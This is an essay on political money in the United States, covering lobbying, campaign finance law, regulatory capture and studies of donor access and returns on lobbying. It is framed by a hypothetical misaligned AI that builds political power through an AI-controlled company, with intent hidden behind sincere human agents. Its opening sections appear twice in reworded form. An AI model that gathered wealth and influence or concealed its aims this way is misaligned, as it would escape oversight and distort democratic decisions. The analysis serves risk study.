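# Does lawfully earned wealth buy political influence that stolen money cannot, and could an AI-controlled company use it?

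## What lawful money is supposed to buy, and why the question arises for AI

Private money enters politics by many legal routes. In the United States, companies and rich individuals hire lobbyists, pay for election advertising, give to universities and museums, and compete for government contracts. Money also enters politics illegally, as bribes or disguised donations, and some of it comes from crime. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have long studied how much such money influences public decisions, and they agree on less than popular accounts suggest.

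The subject now matters to people who study AI risk. Some writers expect that a capable enough misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, would gather money and turn it into political power, because power helps with almost any goal. It could steal the money or earn it, perhaps through an AI-controlled enterprise, which is a company where an AI makes the important decisions, whoever the company's documents name as owners and directors.

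Whether honest earnings would serve such an AI better than theft depends on whether lawful wealth (money from legal trade, employment or investment, which its owner holds openly) buys influence that illicit wealth (money from theft, fraud or trade in banned goods) cannot. One reason to think so is that much of politics happens on the record. Lobbyists register their clients, campaigns report their donors, and agencies check their contractors, so an owner who cannot explain a fortune has reason to stay away. But until somebody discovers the theft, an official who meets the thief sees only a rich person. The advantage of lawful wealth, if there is one, may therefore be less in what it can buy than in how long the buyer can keep it.

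### Five things money might buy

1. Lobbying access: lobbying is paid effort to persuade officials about laws, rules or contracts, and a company that hires well-connected lobbyists gains access, the chance to put its case to an official in person, which does not guarantee a favourable decision.
2. Campaign influence: a donor helps a candidate to win, or lets it be known that the money could go to an opponent, and the candidate bears the donor's wishes in mind.
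3. Favourable regulation: an industry obtains rules that raise its profits, for instance by keeping out competitors, or escapes rules that would cost it money.
4. Public standing: gifts, sponsorship and a record of ordinary business build a reputation that makes others willing to appear with the giver, work for it or accept its money.
5. Government partnerships: a company supplies something the state needs, and officials who depend on the supply acquire their own reasons to protect the supplier.

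Access and campaign influence are mostly means to other ends, while a company wants favourable regulation for its own sake. Public standing makes the rest easier to get. The five can also conflict. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers US campaign finance law, and its *Who can and can't contribute* lists federal contractors among those whose contributions campaigns may not accept. A company that wins a government partnership therefore loses one route to campaign influence.

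Several of the five depend on legitimacy, which is acceptance by officials and the public that an actor has a right to its position and may take part in public decisions. People may accept an actor whether or not they should. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate attorney who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created a federal railroad regulator. He wrote that the regulator satisfied the popular demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". In their edited volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) note that once a regulator exists, an industry can point its critics to it as proof that someone is protecting the public. By Olney's reasoning, the railroads would gain legitimacy even if the supervision didn't deserve trust. Similarly, few people might be willing to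 give an AI a say in public decisions if it openly asked for one, but a company it ran could be accepted as companies ordinarily are.

### Three tests for political money

Three tests determine whether political money is clean or dirty, though people talk as if there were one. The owner must have earned the money lawfully, the giver must be legally allowed to give, and the gift must follow the rules on amounts, names and reporting.

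Suppose a Canadian software engineer in Toronto saves $500 from her salary and sends it, in her own name, to a candidate for the US Senate in Ohio. The donation is illegal even though she earned the money lawfully, because federal law bars foreign nationals from contributing or spending in any federal, state or local election, as the FEC's *Foreign nationals* explains. If she moved to Cleveland and got a green card, she could legally give the same $500, since permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals, according to the legal commentary *FEC Deadlocks on Foreign National Contributions*.

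A donation can fail only the third test. A straw donor gives to a campaign in their own name with someone else's money, which is illegal in the United States. The FEC gives the example of someone who has already contributed the maximum and hands cash to another person to give to the same candidate. The money may be honest and the giver eligible, but the donation is illegal because it hides whose money it is. By contrast, a burglar with US citizenship who sells the loot and openly gives $500 has committed burglary, but neither his eligibility nor the way he gave violates campaign finance law.

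Honest earning therefore settles only one of the three questions for an AI. Whether the AI, or a company it runs, is an eligible giver depends on the law of persons and corporations, not on how the money was earned.

### Contributions, independent spending and super PACs

US law treats direct contributions to a candidate differently from independent spending. The campaign decides how to use a direct contribution, and the law limits its size. An individual may give a candidate up to $3,500 per election, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Supreme Court Strikes Down Campaign Finance Limits* (2026). Independent spending pays for advertisements or other efforts for or against a candidate, without coordination with any campaign.

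Two court decisions in 2010 freed independent spending from most limits. In *Citizens United v. FEC* the Supreme Court struck down prohibitions on political spending by corporations. In March the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia applied the same reasoning to SpeechNow, a group that made only independent expenditures. A lower court had refused to block the $5,000 limit on gifts to such groups, according to the FEC's summary of the case. The appeals court found that *Citizens United* left the government no anti-corruption interest in limiting those gifts, but it upheld the disclosure requirements, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Strikes Down Caps on Contributions to Independent Expenditure Committees* (2010) quotes the judges' caution that limits on direct contributions to candidates still stood.

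That ruling led to the super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The legal reasoning assumes that a candidate who cannot direct the money has made no bargain for it. Critics answer that candidates can see who paid for the advertisements, and can feel grateful to donors or afraid of them without any coordination. Disclosure strengthens both feelings because it tells candidates who the donors are. It also reveals donors' names to journalists and prosecutors, which is a bigger problem for donors with illicit wealth than for those with lawful wealth.

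The Supreme Court again moved the boundary between direct and independent money on 30 June 2026, when it struck down, by six votes to three, the caps on what political parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates. For 2026 those caps had run from $65,300 to $130,600 for House races and up to $4 million for Senate races, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down coordinated campaign spending limits* (2026). Restrictions on coordination by individuals and super PACs remain, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits On Coordination Between Political Parties And Candidates* (2026). But an individual may give a national party committee up to $44,300 a year, and parties can now in effect pass that money to campaigns, according to Campaigns & Elections.

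### Stigler's theory of regulatory capture

Favourable regulation is potentially the most valuable of the five goods, and it has the most developed theory. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is steered away from the public interest towards the industry it regulates. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although he did not use the phrase. He argued that industries, as a rule, acquire their own regulation, and that it operates mainly for their benefit.

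Stigler began with the state's power to coerce, which no one else may lawfully use. An industry can profit from that power in four ways: through cash subsidies, barriers to new competitors, measures against substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) and official price-fixing. Industries usually don't favour cash, because it attracts new firms that take a share. Stigler's example was the quota on oil imports, which cost American consumers $5 billion a year or more in higher prices. The industry would have been as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, except that existing refiners would have had to share it with every new refiner. Barriers to entry avoid this problem. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

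In Stigler's account, democracies grant industries these favours because voters stay ignorant of them while the industries organise. A voter loses only a little from each favour and would have to spend time to learn about it, whereas the industry gains a great deal. A politician who refuses ten large industries their favours can expect all ten to work for a more obliging successor. In return for favours, an industry provides the two things a party needs, votes and resources. The resources include campaign contributions, fund-raising and jobs for party workers.

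Stigler also conjectured that this is why so many politicians are lawyers. Everyone employs lawyers, so a company can reward a congressman by taking its business to his firm, whereas it would have to bribe a congressman who was a physician. This is an advantage of lawful wealth, since a company with ordinary legal bills can reward a politician through its regular accounts.

To test the theory Stigler looked at trucks. By the early 1930s trucks were taking freight from the railroads, and every state limited their weight and dimensions. Some limits carried the railroads' fingerprints. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but 14,000 pounds on trucks that served only one. For the states as a whole he estimated an equation of the form

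weight limit = *a* + *b* × (trucks per 1,000 farm population) + *c* × (average length of railroad haul) + *d* × (share of highways with a high-grade surface).

The first variable stands for the strength of farmers who wanted heavy trucks, the second for how little the railroads had to fear, since trucks beat them mainly on short hauls, and the third for the public's worry about damage to roads. Stigler ran the equation for four-wheel and six-wheel trucks. He reported that higher weight limits went with more farm trucks, longer rail hauls and better roads, as he expected, and that all three variables were statistically significant.

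The result is suggestive, but other explanations fit it too. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, report Carpenter's objection that states with long rail hauls may have had fewer people per square mile. Goods then travel further by rail and heavy trucks endanger fewer people, so a legislature that cared only for public safety could have written the same limits. Stigler's second test, on occupational licensing, was weaker still, and he admitted that its results were "not robust". Within about a decade of his paper, the United States had also deregulated airlines and trucking and adopted environmental rules that industry opposed. These changes count against the strong version of his thesis, but I think his account of incentives survives.

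## What lawful money is supposed to buy, and why the question arises for AI

Companies and rich individuals in the United States have many legal ways to put money into politics, such as hiring lobbyists, paying for election advertising, giving to universities and museums, and competing for government contracts. Money also enters politics illegally, as bribes or disguised donations, and some of it comes from crime. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have long studied how much this money influences public decisions, and they agree on less than popular accounts suggest.

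The subject now matters to people who study AI risk because some writers expect a capable enough misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, to gather money and turn it into political power, which helps with almost any goal. It could steal the money, or it could earn it, perhaps through an AI-controlled enterprise, which is a company where an AI makes the important decisions regardless of who its legal owners and directors are.

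Whether honest earnings would serve an AI seeking political influence better than theft depends on whether lawful wealth buys influence that illicit wealth cannot. Lawful wealth here means money from legal trade, employment or investment that its owner holds openly, and illicit wealth means money from theft, fraud or trade in banned goods. One reason to think lawful wealth has this advantage is that much political activity is on the record. Lobbyists register their clients, campaigns report their donors, and agencies check their contractors, so an owner who cannot explain a fortune has reason to stay away. But until someone discovers the theft, an official who meets the thief sees only a rich person. Any advantage of lawful wealth may therefore lie less in what influence it can buy than in how long the buyer keeps that influence.

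### Five things money might buy

1. Lobbying access: lobbying is paid effort to persuade officials about laws, rules or contracts, and a company that hires well-connected lobbyists gains access, the chance to put its case to an official in person, which does not guarantee a favourable decision.
2. Campaign influence: a donor helps a candidate to win, or lets it be known that the money could go to an opponent, and the candidate bears the donor's wishes in mind.
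3. Favourable regulation: an industry obtains rules that raise its profits, for instance by keeping out competitors, or escapes rules that would cost it money.
4. Public standing: gifts, sponsorship and a record of ordinary business build a reputation that makes others willing to appear with the giver, work for it or accept its money.
5. Government partnerships: a company supplies something the state needs, and officials who depend on the supply acquire their own reasons to protect the supplier.

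A company wants access and campaign influence mostly as means to other things, but it wants favourable regulation for its own sake. Public standing makes the others easier to get. The five can also conflict. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers US campaign finance law, and its *Who can and can't contribute* lists federal contractors among the givers whose money campaigns may not accept, so a company that wins a federal contract loses one route to campaign influence.

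Legitimacy underlies several of the five. It means acceptance, by officials and the public, that an actor has a right to its position and may take part in public decisions, whether or not that acceptance is deserved. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate attorney who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, under which a federal commission supervised the railroads. He wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Carpenter and Moss (2014) note in their edited volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that once a regulator exists, an industry can point its critics to it as proof that someone is protecting the public. On Olney's reasoning, the railroads would gain legitimacy even if the supervision did not deserve trust. Similarly,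 an AI that openly asked for a say in public decisions might find few people willing to grant it one, while a company it ran could be accepted as companies ordinarily are.

### Three tests for political money

Political money is clean only if it passes three tests. The owner must have earned it lawfully, the law must allow the giver to give, and the gift must follow the rules on amounts, names and reporting.

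Suppose a Canadian software engineer in Toronto saves $500 from her salary and sends it, in her own name, to a candidate for the US Senate in Ohio. The donation is illegal even though she earned the money lawfully. The FEC's *Foreign nationals* explains that federal law bars foreign nationals from contributing or spending in any federal, state or local election. If she moved to Cleveland and got a green card, she could legally donate the same $500, since permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals, according to the legal commentary *FEC Deadlocks on Foreign National Contributions*.

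A donation can fail only the third test. A straw donor is a person who gives to a campaign in their own name with someone else's money, which is illegal in the United States. The FEC gives the example of someone who has already contributed the maximum and gives another person money to contribute to the same candidate. The money may be honestly earned and the giver eligible, but the donation is illegal because it hides whose money it is. A burglar with US citizenship who sells the loot and openly gives $500 has the opposite problem, because his crime is the burglary, though he is an eligible giver and hid nothing from the campaign.

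Earning money honestly therefore settles only one of the three questions for an AI. Whether the AI, or a company it runs, is eligible to give depends on the law of persons and corporations, and a longer record of honest trade will not change the answer.

### Contributions, independent spending and super PACs

US law treats money given to a candidate differently from money spent on a candidate's behalf. A direct contribution goes to the campaign, which decides how to use it, and the law caps the amount. An individual may give a candidate up to $3,500 per election, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Supreme Court Strikes Down Campaign Finance Limits* (2026). Independent spending pays for advertisements or other efforts for or against a candidate, without coordinating with any campaign.

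Two court decisions in 2010 freed independent spending from most limits. In *Citizens United v. FEC* the Supreme Court struck down bans on independent political spending by corporations. In March the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia applied the same reasoning to SpeechNow, a group that made only independent expenditures. A lower court had refused to block the $5,000 limit on contributions to such groups, according to the FEC's case summary. The Campaign Legal Center's *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* reports that the appeals court found that *Citizens United* left the government no anti-corruption interest in limiting those contributions, but upheld the disclosure requirements. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Strikes Down Caps on Contributions to Independent Expenditure Committees* (2010) quotes the judges as saying that their ruling did not affect the limits on direct contributions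 to candidates.

That ruling led to the super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The legal reasoning assumes that a candidate who cannot direct the money has made no bargain for it. The obvious reply is that candidates can see who paid for the advertisements, and can feel grateful or afraid without any coordination. Disclosure strengthens both reactions by telling candidates who the donor is. It also shows the donor's name to journalists and prosecutors, which troubles a donor with illicit wealth more than one with lawful wealth.

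The Supreme Court shifted the line between direct and independent money again on 30 June 2026, when it struck down, by six votes to three, the caps on what political parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates. For 2026 those caps had run from $65,300 to $130,600 for congressional campaigns and up to $4 million for Senate candidates, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down coordinated campaign spending limits* (2026). Mondaq's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits On Coordination Between Political Parties And Candidates* (2026) reports that restrictions on coordination by individuals and super PACs remain. But an individual may give a national party committee up to $44,300 a year, and according to Campaigns & Elections, parties can now in effect pass that money to campaigns.

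### Stigler's theory of regulatory capture

Of the five goods, favourable regulation has the most developed theory. Regulatory capture is the shift of regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry it regulates. The Chicago economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although he did not use the term "regulatory capture". He argued that industries, as a rule, acquire their own regulation, and that it operates mainly for their benefit.

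Stigler began with what a government has to sell. Only the state may lawfully coerce, and an industry can profit from that power in four ways: cash subsidies, barriers to new competitors, measures against substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) and official price-fixing. Industries usually do not favour cash, because it attracts new companies that take a share. His example was the quota on oil imports, which cost American consumers $5 billion a year or more in higher prices. The industry would have been as happy with $2.5 billion in cash if existing refiners had not had to share it with every new one. Barriers to entry avoid this problem. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

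Stigler argues that democracies grant favours to industries because each voter loses too little from a favour to spend time learning about it, while the industry gains enough to organise. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries can expect all ten to work to elect a more obliging successor. In return for favours, an industry gives a party the two things a party needs, votes and resources. The resources include campaign contributions, fund-raising and jobs for party workers.

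Stigler also guessed at why so many politicians are lawyers. Everyone employs lawyers, so a company can reward a congressman by giving his firm its legal work, whereas it would have to bribe a congressman who was a physician. Stigler was not writing about criminals, but by the same reasoning a company with ordinary legal bills can pay a politician through its normal accounts, while a thief with no visible business would have more trouble explaining the payment.

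To test the theory Stigler looked at trucks. By the early 1930s trucks were taking freight from the railroads, and every state limited their weight and dimensions. In some places the railroads' part in this was plain. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but 14,000 pounds on trucks that served only one. For the states as a whole he estimated an equation of the form

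weight limit = *a* + *b* × (trucks per 1,000 farm population) + *c* × (average length of railroad haul) + *d* × (share of highways with a high-grade surface).

Stigler used farm trucks as a proxy for the strength of farmers who wanted heavy vehicles on the road. He used the length of rail hauls as a proxy for how little the railroads had to fear from trucks, which beat them mainly over short distances, and highway quality as a proxy for the public's worry about damage to roads. He ran the equation for four-wheel and for six-wheel trucks and reported that all three variables were statistically significant. As he expected, more farm trucks, longer rail hauls and better roads went with higher weight limits.

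Other explanations fit the same numbers. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, report Carpenter's objection that states with long rail hauls may have had fewer people per square mile. In such states goods travel further by rail and heavy trucks endanger fewer people, so a legislature that cared only about public safety could have set the same limits. Stigler's second test, on occupational licensing, gave even weaker results, which he called "not robust". His account of the incentives has held up better than this evidence, but later events counted against the strong version of his thesis. In the late 1970s and early 1980s the United States deregulated airlines and trucking, and in the same era it adopted environmental rules that industry opposed.

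### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss think that scholars since Stigler have diagnosed capture far too easily. Any regulation leaves somebody better off, so a researcher who goes looking for winners will find them. Olney's letter became a standard exhibit, yet it shows only that one interested observer expected the commission to come round to the railroads' view. On their definition, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it should show:

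1. an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong;
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Engstrom (2013) observes that the usual definition of capture assumes some idea of the public interest, so anyone alleging capture has to make a difficult judgment about what policy would otherwise have been. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests defining the public interest by the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This works well when an agency drifts from its instructions, but less well when the industry helped to write the statute, as in Stigler's trucking case.

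Because capture requires deliberate action, showing that an industry had a motive is not enough to prove it, though this is the most common shortcut. Carpenter and Moss concede that this strict standard may miss real cases, but they judge false alarms to be the more frequent error. They consider the Civil Aeronautics Board probably the closest American case to a full demonstration of capture, yet even there they find the airlines' causal role hard to prove. Failure to prove capture is therefore weak evidence that it didn't occur, especially where influence leaves few documents.

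Capture also comes in degrees. In strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with entirely new regulation. In weak capture, the industry has reduced the benefits of regulation, but the public still gains on balance. Capture can add rules, but corrosive capture makes rules or their enforcement weaker than the public interest requires. Federal preemption, in which a national law or rule overrides state laws on the same subject, can serve this purpose. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies issued rulings that freed the banks they supervised from state mortgage laws.

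Definitions of regulatory capture differ on whether it includes bribery. The legal article *Regulatory Capture* classes bribery as corruption and excludes it. Carpenter and Moss don't limit capture to particular mechanisms, and their survey includes implicit bribes, threats of retaliation and regulators slowly coming to think like the people they regulate. Their broader usage is better for comparing lawful and illicit wealth, because the narrower one would limit capture to lawful methods by definition.

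AI has the features that make regulators rely on companies. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, lists fast-moving technology, concentrated resources and agencies that know less than the firms they oversee. Officials ask the leading companies for advice, and the companies recommend standards that resemble their own practices and that smaller rivals struggle to meet. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that this can happen without corruption, through ordinary contact between officials and companies, but notes that in recent decades technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors.

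Dickinson's main illustration is California's privacy law of 2018. A wealthy property developer funded a ballot initiative for strong privacy rights, and legislators rushed through their own statute to forestall it, relying in part on language and guidance from lobbyists and industry insiders. Lawful money thus forced the issue and helped shape the outcome. The episode shows clearly enough that industry acted, but proving capture would also require showing what the public interest required and how far the statute fell short of it. Dickinson concludes that legislators should mostly leave new technology to existing law, which is the kind of step from capture to less regulation that Carpenter and Moss ask scholars to take more slowly.

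Both writers are describing companies run by people. An AI-controlled company could have the same advantage in expertise, perhaps a larger one, but its intent would be harder to prove. Historians and investigators look for evidence of intent in letters, testimony and the minutes of meetings. If the company's lobbyists and directors sincerely believed they were pursuing its commercial interests, their papers would record only commercial motives, even if the AI instructing them wanted the regulator weakened for reasons of its own.

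## What donations and lobbying measurably buy in the United States

A historian has to reconstruct years of events to prove that an industry captured its regulator. Political scientists and economists have also asked narrower questions, such as whether a donor gets a meeting more easily than other people, or how much a dollar of lobbying changes the odds that a proposal becomes law. Even these are hard to answer, because people give money to politicians who already agree with them. If an oil company donates to a senator who then votes for drilling, the money may have changed the vote, or the company may have picked a senator who always favoured drilling. Donations can also win votes and still seem to have no effect, if donors give to legislators whose votes are uncertain and ignore reliable allies.

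### Do donors get better meetings?

An experiment avoids this problem because the researcher decides at random which politicians hear about the money. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports one conducted in the summer of 2013 with CREDO Action, a liberal political organisation of about 3.5 million members. CREDO was seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical, and it approached all 191 House members from one party who had not yet cosponsored it. In each district, about a dozen CREDO members who had given to political campaigns agreed to attend a meeting. CREDO then e-mailed the office asking for thirty minutes with the representative or, failing that, with an aide.

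Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into groups of three with similar voting records, ideology and districts, and picked one office from each group at random. That office received an e-mail requesting a meeting with "local campaign donors". The other two received the same e-mail, except that it described the visitors as "local constituents". All the visitors were both constituents and donors, so both descriptions were true. Neither version named the visitors, and the donor version didn't claim that they had given to that representative. CREDO's staff sent one reminder and used prepared scripts to answer questions, so that they wouldn't favour one group by accident.

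| Most senior person the office offered | "Constituents" (127 offices) | "Donors" (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| The representative | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The representative or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official, down to legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were about five times as likely to get the representative or the chief of staff, and more than three times as likely to get some senior official. If the wording made no difference, gaps this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The gap for representatives alone is less certain (7 in 100), and the gap in the last row could easily be due to chance. Donors got meetings with more senior people, but there is little sign that they got more meetings. (The article's text gives 56.7% and 51.6% as the shares of offices that scheduled a meeting,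 but its table shows that these are the shares that did not.) The ratio in the second row is based on only eight offices out of 64 and three out of 127, so a few offices deciding differently would have changed it a good deal.

The experiment can't explain why the offices did this. Staff may have hoped for donations, or assumed that donors know more about policy or care more about the bill. Kalla and Broockman add in *How Campaign Money Facilitates Access to Policymakers* that staff may have taken the mention of donors as an implicit threat. The experiment also doesn't show that the meetings changed policy. Nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and the House never voted on it. The visitors were also asking legislators to support a bill that CREDO presented as popular with their base, which is a more welcome request than one from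 an opponent.

The offices in the study offered meetings to donors whose names they did not have, so they cannot have checked where the donors' money came from. At this first stage, a donor with stolen money would do as well as one who had earned it lawfully.

Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez (2020), in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, looked for the same advantage in local government by sending public records requests to municipalities in California, Texas, Florida, New York and Pennsylvania. They found no evidence that donors fared better than engaged citizens. Formally citing the freedom of information law, however, raised the share of municipalities that complied and shortened the wait for a first reply.

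The two results are compatible. Officials can favour donors more easily when they have discretion. A municipality must by law release records to whoever asks, but no law obliges a congressman to meet anybody, and his time is scarce. A House member also needs money for an expensive campaign every two years, while a city clerk who handles records usually runs no campaign. Still, the null result is a reason not to assume that a donation gets better treatment from every part of government.

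Lobbying records also suggest that donations, if they help at all, maintain friendships more than they win over opponents. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who lobby in the United States for foreign clients to report their contacts with officials and their campaign contributions. Liu (2022), in *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, used software to classify thousands of these reports from 1998 to 2019 by whether a request for access succeeded. The lobbyists asked almost exclusively for meetings with legislators to whom they had given. Those who had given succeeded more often, but only with legislators of their own party and similar ideology. Liu does not claim that the donations caused this, and lobbyists may both donate to and meet with legislators who are already their friends.

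### Contributions and votes

A meeting is worth little if the official then does what he would have done anyway. The economist Gordon Tullock raised a similar doubt in 1972 when he asked why there was so little money in American politics if money bought so much. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) revisited his question with later figures. Defence contractors and people associated with them gave about $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defence procurement. The sugar industry gave $192,000 in 1985, and one economist estimated that without this money the House would have ended the sugar subsidy, then worth over $1 billion a year to producers.

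If such bargains were real, other companies would rush to get them. Yet 40 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had no political action committee (PAC), the fund through which a company's managers give to candidates. Only 4 per cent of PAC contributions came near the legal limit of $10,000 per candidate, and the average was $1,700. Ansolabehere (2013), in *What Is the Place of Corporate Money in Democratic Politics?*, makes the same point against theories in which one company gets a great deal for very little because many politicians compete for its support.

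Ansolabehere and colleagues also reviewed nearly 40 studies of whether PAC contributions change how members of Congress vote. In three out of four cases, the contributions had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's position. They then ran their own test, using the scores from 0 to 100 that the US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, gave House members for their votes between 1978 and 1994. In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with at most 2 more points, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican added more than 30. The effect of contributions vanished when they tested whether each member's votes changed as the contributions he received did.

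Their explanation is that most donors are not trying to buy influence. About 21 million Americans gave in the 2000 election, roughly $115 each, much as they give to charity. Total spending in elections for governor rose in proportion to personal income. It did not rise with the state's budget, as it would if donors were bidding for a share of that budget. Because candidates can raise money from millions of small donors, no single industry has much leverage over them.

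This part of the argument is dated because it describes a system in which almost all campaign money arrived in limited amounts, before the 2010 court decisions that produced super PACs. Kalla and Broockman report that independent groups spent over $1 billion in 2012, more than twice as much as in 2008. An industry that can spend without limit on one race may have leverage that a $1,700 contribution never gave it. The evidence on votes also covers only the end of the legislative process. Most bills never reach a vote, and a study of votes would not detect a company getting a clause inserted in committee or a bill it opposes shelved.

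Interest groups seem to value that earlier stage more. In 1997 and 1998 they spent about $3 billion on lobbying, ten times what their PACs gave to candidates.

### The 2004 tax holiday

The most quoted figure for what lobbying earns comes from a tax law. The United States taxed its companies on their worldwide profits, but they could postpone the tax on foreign profits for as long as they kept the money abroad. The American Jobs Creation Act of 2004 gave them one year to bring these profits home at a rate of at most 5.25 per cent instead of the usual 35. Companies brought home $312 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor (2009).

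The return on lobbying for this law can be calculated unusually exactly, because companies had to disclose in their audited accounts how much money they brought back under it. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) identified 93 companies that had lobbied for the provision. They spent $282.7 million on lobbying, brought back about $208 billion and saved about $62.5 billion in tax. That is a return of about $220 for every dollar spent on lobbying, or 22,000 per cent. The drug company Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and saved more than $2 billion.

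The division is correct, but it counts all the tax the lobbying companies saved, whether or not their lobbying caused the saving. Suppose a company has $10 billion abroad and spends $10 million on lobbying for the tax holiday. The law passes and the company saves about $3 billion, an apparent return of $300 per dollar. If the law would have passed anyway, the lobbying earned nothing. If the lobbying raised the chance of passage by one percentage point, it was worth one per cent of $3 billion, or $30 million, which is a return of $3 per dollar.

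Selection also inflates the apparent return. The companies with the most money abroad stood to save the most from the law, so they were the most likely to lobby for it. Companies that never lobbied got the same low rate, so the same method would give them an infinite return on lobbying. They account for about $90 billion of the repatriated profits that Alexander and colleagues analysed, on which they could have saved as much as $27 billion.

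The events of 2004 also suggest that a trade dispute, rather than lobbying, created the opportunity for the tax cut. *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004* (Chen, Gunny and Ramanna, 2014) describes how the World Trade Organization ruled an American export subsidy illegal, and how the European Union began in March 2004 to impose tariffs that rose every month until Congress repealed the subsidy. Repeal would save the Treasury about $50 billion. A large corporate tax cut became politically possible only then, and companies competed over what form it should take. More than fifty multinationals formed a coalition for the repatriation holiday, exporters without much money abroad lobbied for tax relief on domestic manufacturing, and Congress gave something to both groups.

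Chen and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of lobbying. For 513 politically active companies with foreign operations, they measured how much each company's political spending rose from the previous Congress to the one that passed the law. To separate spending on the tax holiday from other spending, they used the ideology of the legislator to whom each company had previously given the most. They reasoned that a company with a conservative ally needs to lobby less for a tax cut, and that the relationship began before the campaign for the holiday. An extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with about $32 million in tax savings, a seventh of the earlier figure, and they consider this an upper bound.

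Even $32 is probably too high. The rate was the same for every company, so a company's saving depended on how much money it had abroad and chose to bring home. Lobbying harder probably wouldn't have increased that amount, except by influencing the details of the provision. The estimate may therefore still include some of the selection bias the method was meant to remove, if companies with conservative allies also differ in how much they keep overseas.

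Calculating the return on a law that passed also leaves out the campaigns that failed. In 2011, Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and others formed a coalition to seek a second tax holiday. They spent $760,000 and stopped in March 2012 after concluding that Congress had no interest in one that year. The companies were as skilled as before, but Congress's own scorekeepers estimated that another holiday would cost $80 billion, according to Citizens for Tax Justice, a group that opposed it, and this time no foreign trade ruling had provided the money. According to George, writing for the research group MapLight, 20 multinationals with much to gain from such a tax break spent $950 million on influencing the federal government from 2008 to 2017. That sum covers all their political aims, so it can't be attributed to one tax provision, but it gives an idea of the spending left out when only a successful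 campaign is counted.

Unreported spending would lower the return further. Nagaraj, who used smartphone location data to look for unreported meetings, describes companies that avoid reaching the disclosure thresholds or may not comply. Mazza, who helped produce the 22,000 per cent figure, told The Christian Science Monitor that nobody knows whether such a return is typical, because the benefit of lobbying usually cannot be measured.

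Companies had argued that profits brought home under the tax holiday would pay for domestic investment and jobs. *Watch What I Do, Not What I Say* (Dharmapala, Foley and Forbes, 2009) found that the holiday did not increase domestic investment, employment or research spending, even at the companies that had lobbied for it on those grounds. Pfizer brought back $37 billion, the most of any company, and announced thousands of layoffs in 2005, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2011).

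Whatever its true return, the tax holiday was useful only to those with declared foreign profits. A thief could have hired the same lobbyists, but he would have had no such profits to tax at the lower rate. Much favourable regulation, such as a quota, a licence or a tax break, is likewise valuable only to the owner of a lawful business that it covers. An owner who might be arrested next year also has less reason to start a relationship with politicians. Earlier research had found that companies usually benefit from politicians only after a long relationship, which is why Chen and colleagues limited their study to companies with at least five years of history.

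### Small odds and large prizes

A better estimate of the return on lobbying has to include the proposals that failed. For *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Kang (2015) collected every federal energy proposal introduced in the 2007–2008 Congress, except those in spending bills. Companies care about particular provisions, which can move from bill to bill. For instance, a tax credit for solar power first appeared in an energy bill that died, then became law as part of the bank bailout. Kang therefore compared the texts of thousands of bill sections to follow each provision, and identified 538 separate policies, of which Congress enacted 45.

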